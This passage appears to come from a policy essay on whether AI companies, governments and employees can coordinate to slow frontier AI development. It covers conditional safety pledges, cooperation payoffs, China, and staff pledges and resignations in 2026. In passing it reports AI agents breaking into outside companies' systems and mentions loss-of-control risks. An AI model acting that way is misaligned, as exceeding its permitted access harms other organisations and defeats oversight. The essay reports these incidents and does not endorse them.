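Companies also make their own safety promises, some of which depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic pledged to halt development if conditions became dangerous, but later retreated from this pledge. Quartz reported that the company attributed the decision to a political climate that valued national competitiveness over precaution.

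An unconditional promise to stop puts a company at a disadvantage if rivals carry on, so the company is likely to abandon it just when it matters. A conditional promise is easier to keep. But a clause like OpenAI's lets the company do less on safety if a rival does less, without committing it to do more if a rival does more. If every company had only such a clause, one careless release could lower standards throughout the industry, much as players in the simulated race copied an opponent's unsafe choices.

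To encourage restraint, a promise would also have to commit a company to more restraint if its rivals agreed to the same. For example, a company could commit to delaying its next model by three months if its two closest rivals accepted the same delay and the same inspectors. It would lose nothing if they refused, and they would know that it would match their restraint. Amodei's second step points toward such an arrangement, though he has called for governments to help bring it about.

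### A checklist from 2019

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, lists five factors that help make such cooperation possible: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage for one that cheats, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

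A little algebra shows how these fit together. Let *p* be the chance that a rival cooperates, which measures trust. A company gets *U* if both cooperate, *T* if it cheats on a cooperative rival, −*E* if it cooperates alone, and −*D* if neither cooperates. Cooperating is better if

*p*(*U* − *T*) + (1 − *p*)(*D* − *E*) > 0.

Suppose a company's payoff is 10 if both companies cooperate (*U*), 8 if it cheats while its rival cooperates (*T*), 6 if both cheat (*E*) and 4 if it cooperates while its rival cheats (*D*). It should then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If inspectors catch cheating early and reduce *T* to 6, a chance above one-third is enough. But if *T* is 12, cheating is the better choice whatever the rival does. Friendly statements can therefore persuade companies to slow down only if something else has already made cheating unattractive.

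The events of 2026 changed some of the five factors more than others:

| Factor | State of affairs in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trust | Leaders endorsed one another's calls to slow down, but companies could still hide training runs |
| Shared gain | Several leaders agreed that extra time would be valuable for safety |
| Loss from cooperating alone | Still large, since a company that slowed could lose its lead |
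| Advantage from cheating | Still large, since whoever continued could inherit the lead |
| Shared loss | More obvious after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems |

The leaders now seem more convinced that they have a common interest, but a company would still gain about as much by cheating and lose about as much if a rival cheated. Inspections and binding rules could change that. Askell and colleagues also pointed out that being first isn't always an advantage, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research. Where that is true, a company loses less by slowing down than its executives fear.

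### Do the companies really want to slow down?

Skeptics have good reason to doubt that rival developers can hold each other to a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares by advertising a $30 trillion market. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

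Sacks's test is a poor one because refusing to slow down doesn't by itself show that a company is insincere. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sincerely prefers mutual pacing will still race if it expects its rival to race, just as an insincere company would. A company reveals more by accepting measures that would make a later agreement enforceable, such as inspectors, or by supporting a law that would bind it too. Anthropic has done both to some extent. Altman said OpenAI would postpone its sale of shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety, which also has a cost.

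Other evidence favors the skeptics. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented a wide range of new products. Basu adds that, according to *The New York Times*, the company's leadership had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models broke into other organizations' systems. By November, according to Hashim and colleagues, a report suggested that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work. Neither company is behaving as though it had agreed to slow down. Their leaders may want the race to slow down and still intend to win it whether or not it does.

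### Would a slower pace protect today's leaders?

Rivals that agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, which is why competition law restricts such agreements. Companies that agreed to develop AI more slowly could also profit by spending less on research and keeping their customers for longer. Safety audits cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they are a greater burden on newcomers. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, pacing makes both companies richer. The industry's enthusiasm for pacing therefore does not prove that it would be good for everyone else.

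The details of the rules can reduce this danger. Amodei's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require outside tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so most small companies would be exempt. The government could block a model only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research that made those dangers worse, and there would be protections against political favoritism. A limit on the pace of the most capable models would also let companies behind the frontier catch up.

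These are reasonable answers, but they work only if somebody other than the leading companies sets the threshold and the speed. Karpf mainly objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and a public regulator could adopt much of Amodei's plan without giving him control over it. The regulator could also forbid the companies to discuss prices or customers when they meet about safety.

### What if China does not join?

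Amodei accepts that a slowdown by democratic countries alone has a limit. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese ones, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. For example, if American companies were six months ahead and slowed to half speed while their Chinese rivals continued at full speed, the lead would disappear after a year, and the Americans would have delayed their own progress by six months. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but with a six-month lead, a slowdown without China could not provide that much time.

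A longer lead would allow a longer delay, which is one argument for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei supports both these restrictions and talks with Beijing. But the restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach if China's government sees them as an attempt to keep the country permanently behind.

China might join out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the two countries. If a disaster would ruin both, and both governments consider it likely enough, each has a reason to keep to a slower pace as long as it can see the other doing the same. But their estimates of the risk may differ, and a government that thinks the danger is small will prefer to race even if it trusts its rival completely. Joint research on how dangerous the systems are could therefore be as important as negotiating a speed limit.

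Talks between the American and Chinese governments had made only limited progress by the end of 2026. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Yet in early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down calls for cooperation despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. A hotline could help keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither country could use it to check how fast the other was developing AI.

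## Can employees change the pace by acting together or by leaving?

Companies and governments may take years to agree on a slower pace, but engineers who think AI is moving too fast can turn down a project, object to it openly or resign today. Many will do none of these because they expect their company to carry on regardless.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Suppose each year of a researcher's work brings her company's next model forward by two days. If she quits, the company needs four months to hire a successor, who works at half her pace for two months while learning the job and at 90 percent of it after that. The company loses about 0.9 of those two days in the first year, mostly while the job is empty, and 0.2 in each later year. Someone else would therefore do about half of her work in the first year and 90 percent of it afterward.

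The claim is most accurate for routine work that many applicants could do, and least accurate when the person has rare skills or undocumented knowledge. OpenAI's British subsidiary spends £2.3 million a year per employee, which suggests that such people are scarce. If so, the successor will probably come from another AI company, which then has a vacancy to fill. The industry is then short of a researcher until someone new enters the field, unless the person who quit joined a rival, in which case it loses nobody.

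A successor may also do the job less carefully. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes its strongest critics. If 30 people on a team of 100 want to slow down, and they all quit and their replacements want to go fast, nobody is left to object. But an engineer who stays to have influence has to use it at some point, because until then they speed up the work as much as a successor would.

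AI companies make a similar argument about themselves. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the company's staff think no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves, according to TechSpot. This is a stronger claim than "someone else will do it", because it implies that others would do it worse. At most one company can be the most responsible, but if several believe they are, they will all race.

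Free riders reason that a public good will arrive whether or not they help, and researchers who say "If I don't do it, someone else will" reason the same way about a harm. Each researcher may be right that a successor is waiting, but if all the qualified researchers refused, there would be no successors. The excuse also fits badly with the enthusiasm that companies encourage. An engineer who thinks that working weekends brings cures sooner must also think that quitting would delay them, unless the successor would work weekends too.

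### Does one more objector matter?

Staff who object openly face a similar doubt, since a company that ignores 200 objectors will probably ignore 201. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answered this doubt with the example of a shopper buying a chicken. A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 orders another crate only after every 25th purchase. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average.

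Suppose an AI company adds a month of safety testing for every 300 employees who object, and each added month is worth $30 million to society. An engineer who doesn't know how many others have objected has about a 1 in 300 chance of triggering an extra month. The objection is therefore worth $30 million/300, or $100,000, on average, which equals one person's share of the benefit.

That may still not persuade the engineer. Suppose objecting would cost the engineer $20,000 in lost bonuses and bring other people $100,000 in gains. Someone who values other people's gains at a tenth of their own would count the objection as worth $10,000 and keep quiet, while someone who values them at a quarter would count it as worth $25,000 and speak up.

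Philosophers including Julia Nefsky have replied to Kagan that the chance of tipping the outcome can be far lower than his average. The chance depends on what a person knows about the count. An engineer who is sure that between 100 and 199 colleagues will object cannot be the 300th, so by this calculation the objection is worth nothing. If the engineer thinks any number from 250 to 349 is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 100 and the objection is worth $300,000. A public running total can therefore discourage people when it is low and encourage them to join when it is close to the target.

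Nefsky has also argued that some collective harms have no sharp threshold for anyone to cross. A company's decision usually has one, because the company either delays a launch or doesn't. But the threshold may depend on who objects, as well as how many. Executives could ignore 300 objections from the sales department and give way to ten from the team that runs the training computers. An objection that falls well short of the threshold may still be useful if it persuades others to object.

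### Pledges that bind only if others sign

An engineer may be confident that 300 objectors would succeed and still be afraid of being one of only 20. An assurance contract removes that fear because each person's pledge takes effect only if enough others sign. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose that a slower pace is worth $20,000 to each engineer and that the company will agree to it if 300 object. If fewer than 300 do, each objector loses $50,000 in pay and promotions. If 300 or more do, the company can't afford to punish them severely, and each loses only $5,000. An engineer's result depends on how many others act:

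| Others who object or sign | Staying silent | Objecting openly | Signing a pledge that needs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | −$50,000 | 0 |
| 299 | 0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 400 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The pledge removes the $50,000 loss in the top row but not the temptation to free-ride, because in the bottom row the engineer does better by letting the other 400 bear the cost. The organizers can reduce that temptation by setting the target close to the number of people likely to sign, so that each signer has reason to think the pledge would fail without them.

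A pledge can also fail because nobody expects it to succeed. In the top row, signers lose nothing but also gain nothing, so people may not bother to sign. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract. A sponsor promises to pay each signer a small sum, say $500, if the pledge misses its target. People then gain by signing even if hardly anyone else signs. If enough people sign for that reason, the pledge reaches its target and the sponsor pays nothing.

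Someone trustworthy has to keep signers' names secret until enough employees have signed the pledge, or the company could punish those who signed early. The signers also have to do what they promised, and a pledge to refuse certain work is hard to enforce, particularly against someone who would lose a lot of money by keeping it.

Employees of technology companies have acted together without a formal contract. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered to hire them, so signing carried little risk. Altman was back within a week, which showed that the staff could overturn a board decision. But they were defending their leader and the value of their shares, and a campaign to slow AI development might have to oppose that leader and make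 those shares worth less.

Google's staff had a more limited success in 2018. Several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the program with other contractors.

### The July 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees published on July 28, 2026, asks the American government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Fortune that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

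A first-day copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,273 on July 30, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* cites a first-day estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn.

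Many of the signers were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. Most signers therefore risked little, and the statement is weak evidence that staff can persuade an unwilling employer to change course. Even so, 267 of the first day's signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have wanted privacy.

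The statement probably did more to show people what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. In a stag hunt, people may hold back only because each thinks they are alone in wanting to cooperate. A list of a thousand names makes it hard for them to keep believing this.

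The mild request also helped to attract signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the statement "softpedaling", partly because phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger wording, but thought the organizers had found about the best balance between how much the letter said and how many important people would sign it. Organizers of any joint action face this choice, because a demand that would slow a company down may attract too few people, and weakening it until everybody can accept it may leave it with no effect.

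So far the government has done little of what the signers wanted. The White House Accord, two months later, set no limit on the speed of development. The signers had not said what they would do if the government refused, so it faced no stated consequence for refusing. A bolder version could use an assurance contract. For example, researchers might pledge to stop working on AI that designs its own successors once 30 percent of the research staff at each of the four largest companies had made the same pledge. Staff would then not have to worry that stopping would put their company behind another of the four, although companies outside the group could still catch up.

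### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon signed the statement in July. On September 8 he resigned from Anthropic, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He asked fellow researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

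Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That makes his warning more believable than a signature, since he gave up money and no longer gained from a higher valuation, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of how one informed person judged the danger, not of any particular misconduct.

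Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so losing Coxon, a recent recruit, can hardly have slowed its research. But according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, the posts had more than 115 million views by the next day and 169 million by September 13, compared with 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, and paddo attributes the difference to colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon while keeping their jobs.

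Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that concern was greater among more senior employees. Neither resigned, and their posts may have carried more weight because they still worked there, but they had less reason to speak until somebody else had gone first. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who considers extinction very unlikely, wrote in Interconnects that many employees of frontier developers share Coxon's views, though he wasn't sure they were a majority.

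After the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan called on Congress to act, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). But paddo points out that Sanders was already drafting his bill.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development. The next day he reportedly told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei's plan did not include halting training. At the end of November, Amodei revealed a training delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

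The industry was already moving toward these changes before Coxon resigned, so the resignation may not have caused them. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause. On September 6, two days before the resignation, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei cited the rapid acceleration of AI since the summer as one of his two reasons. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published the essay or how many people read it, but the order of events doesn't prove that it did.

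### Could a wider workers' movement do more?

The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that political pressure from outside the AI companies, from workers who lose their jobs to AI, could bring about an international ban on advanced AI research. They offer this as an alternative to a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents to win support for a ban. Serious accidents might never happen, or might happen too late, and a company can present a small one as a glitch it has already fixed. Mass unemployment is harder to explain away, and it would give trade unions and small businesses a reason to care about AI even if they never think about extinction.

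The jobs would have to disappear quickly. If they go gradually, Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to blame themselves for not learning new skills and governments to calm them with small concessions. People who want to stop advanced AI might therefore first have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

The philosophers acknowledge that their plan could do serious harm. Angry, skilled, unemployed people might misuse AI, or voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who are less willing to cooperate with other countries. They reply that society usually allows businesses to replace workers with machines, and that trying to slow automation would probably fail anyway. They also concede that some people would have to speed up automation while others organized its victims. Publishing the plan in a journal has made it fairly likely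 that the public will find out about it, which they concede could defeat it.

The plan also depends on mass unemployment arriving before dangerous AI. Sterri and Skjelbred expect this because investors want to see profitable products before they pay for stronger models. But AI that can design its successors could become dangerous before its release, while most people still have their jobs and a labor movement might have only just begun to form.

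Employees of AI companies can withhold their work, unlike people who have lost their jobs, who can still vote and protest. If the roughly 550 Anthropic employees who signed the July statement all stopped work on the same day, the company couldn't replace them within four months. The argument that someone else will do the work is therefore much weaker for a group than for one person. A strike at one company would still help its rivals, which is a reason to organize across companies.

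AI staff have unusually strong reasons not to strike, however. Many would forfeit shares they have not yet received. Those who already own their shares can better afford to leave, but a slowdown could make those shares worth less. Confidentiality also makes organizing harder, because a researcher who wants to convince the public that a model is dangerous may not be free to describe it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it.

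Replacement by AI may become the greatest obstacle. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was already writing the large majority of the code in the company's own software. If AI agents could immediately take over 80 percent of what the researcher in the first example does, her absence would set the company back by at most 0.4 days a year instead of two, even if it never hired a successor. Employees who want to slow AI down may therefore have more bargaining power now than they will in a few years. The few people who still decide what to train and when to release it could keep theirs longer, but executives can fill those jobs with people who want to go fast.
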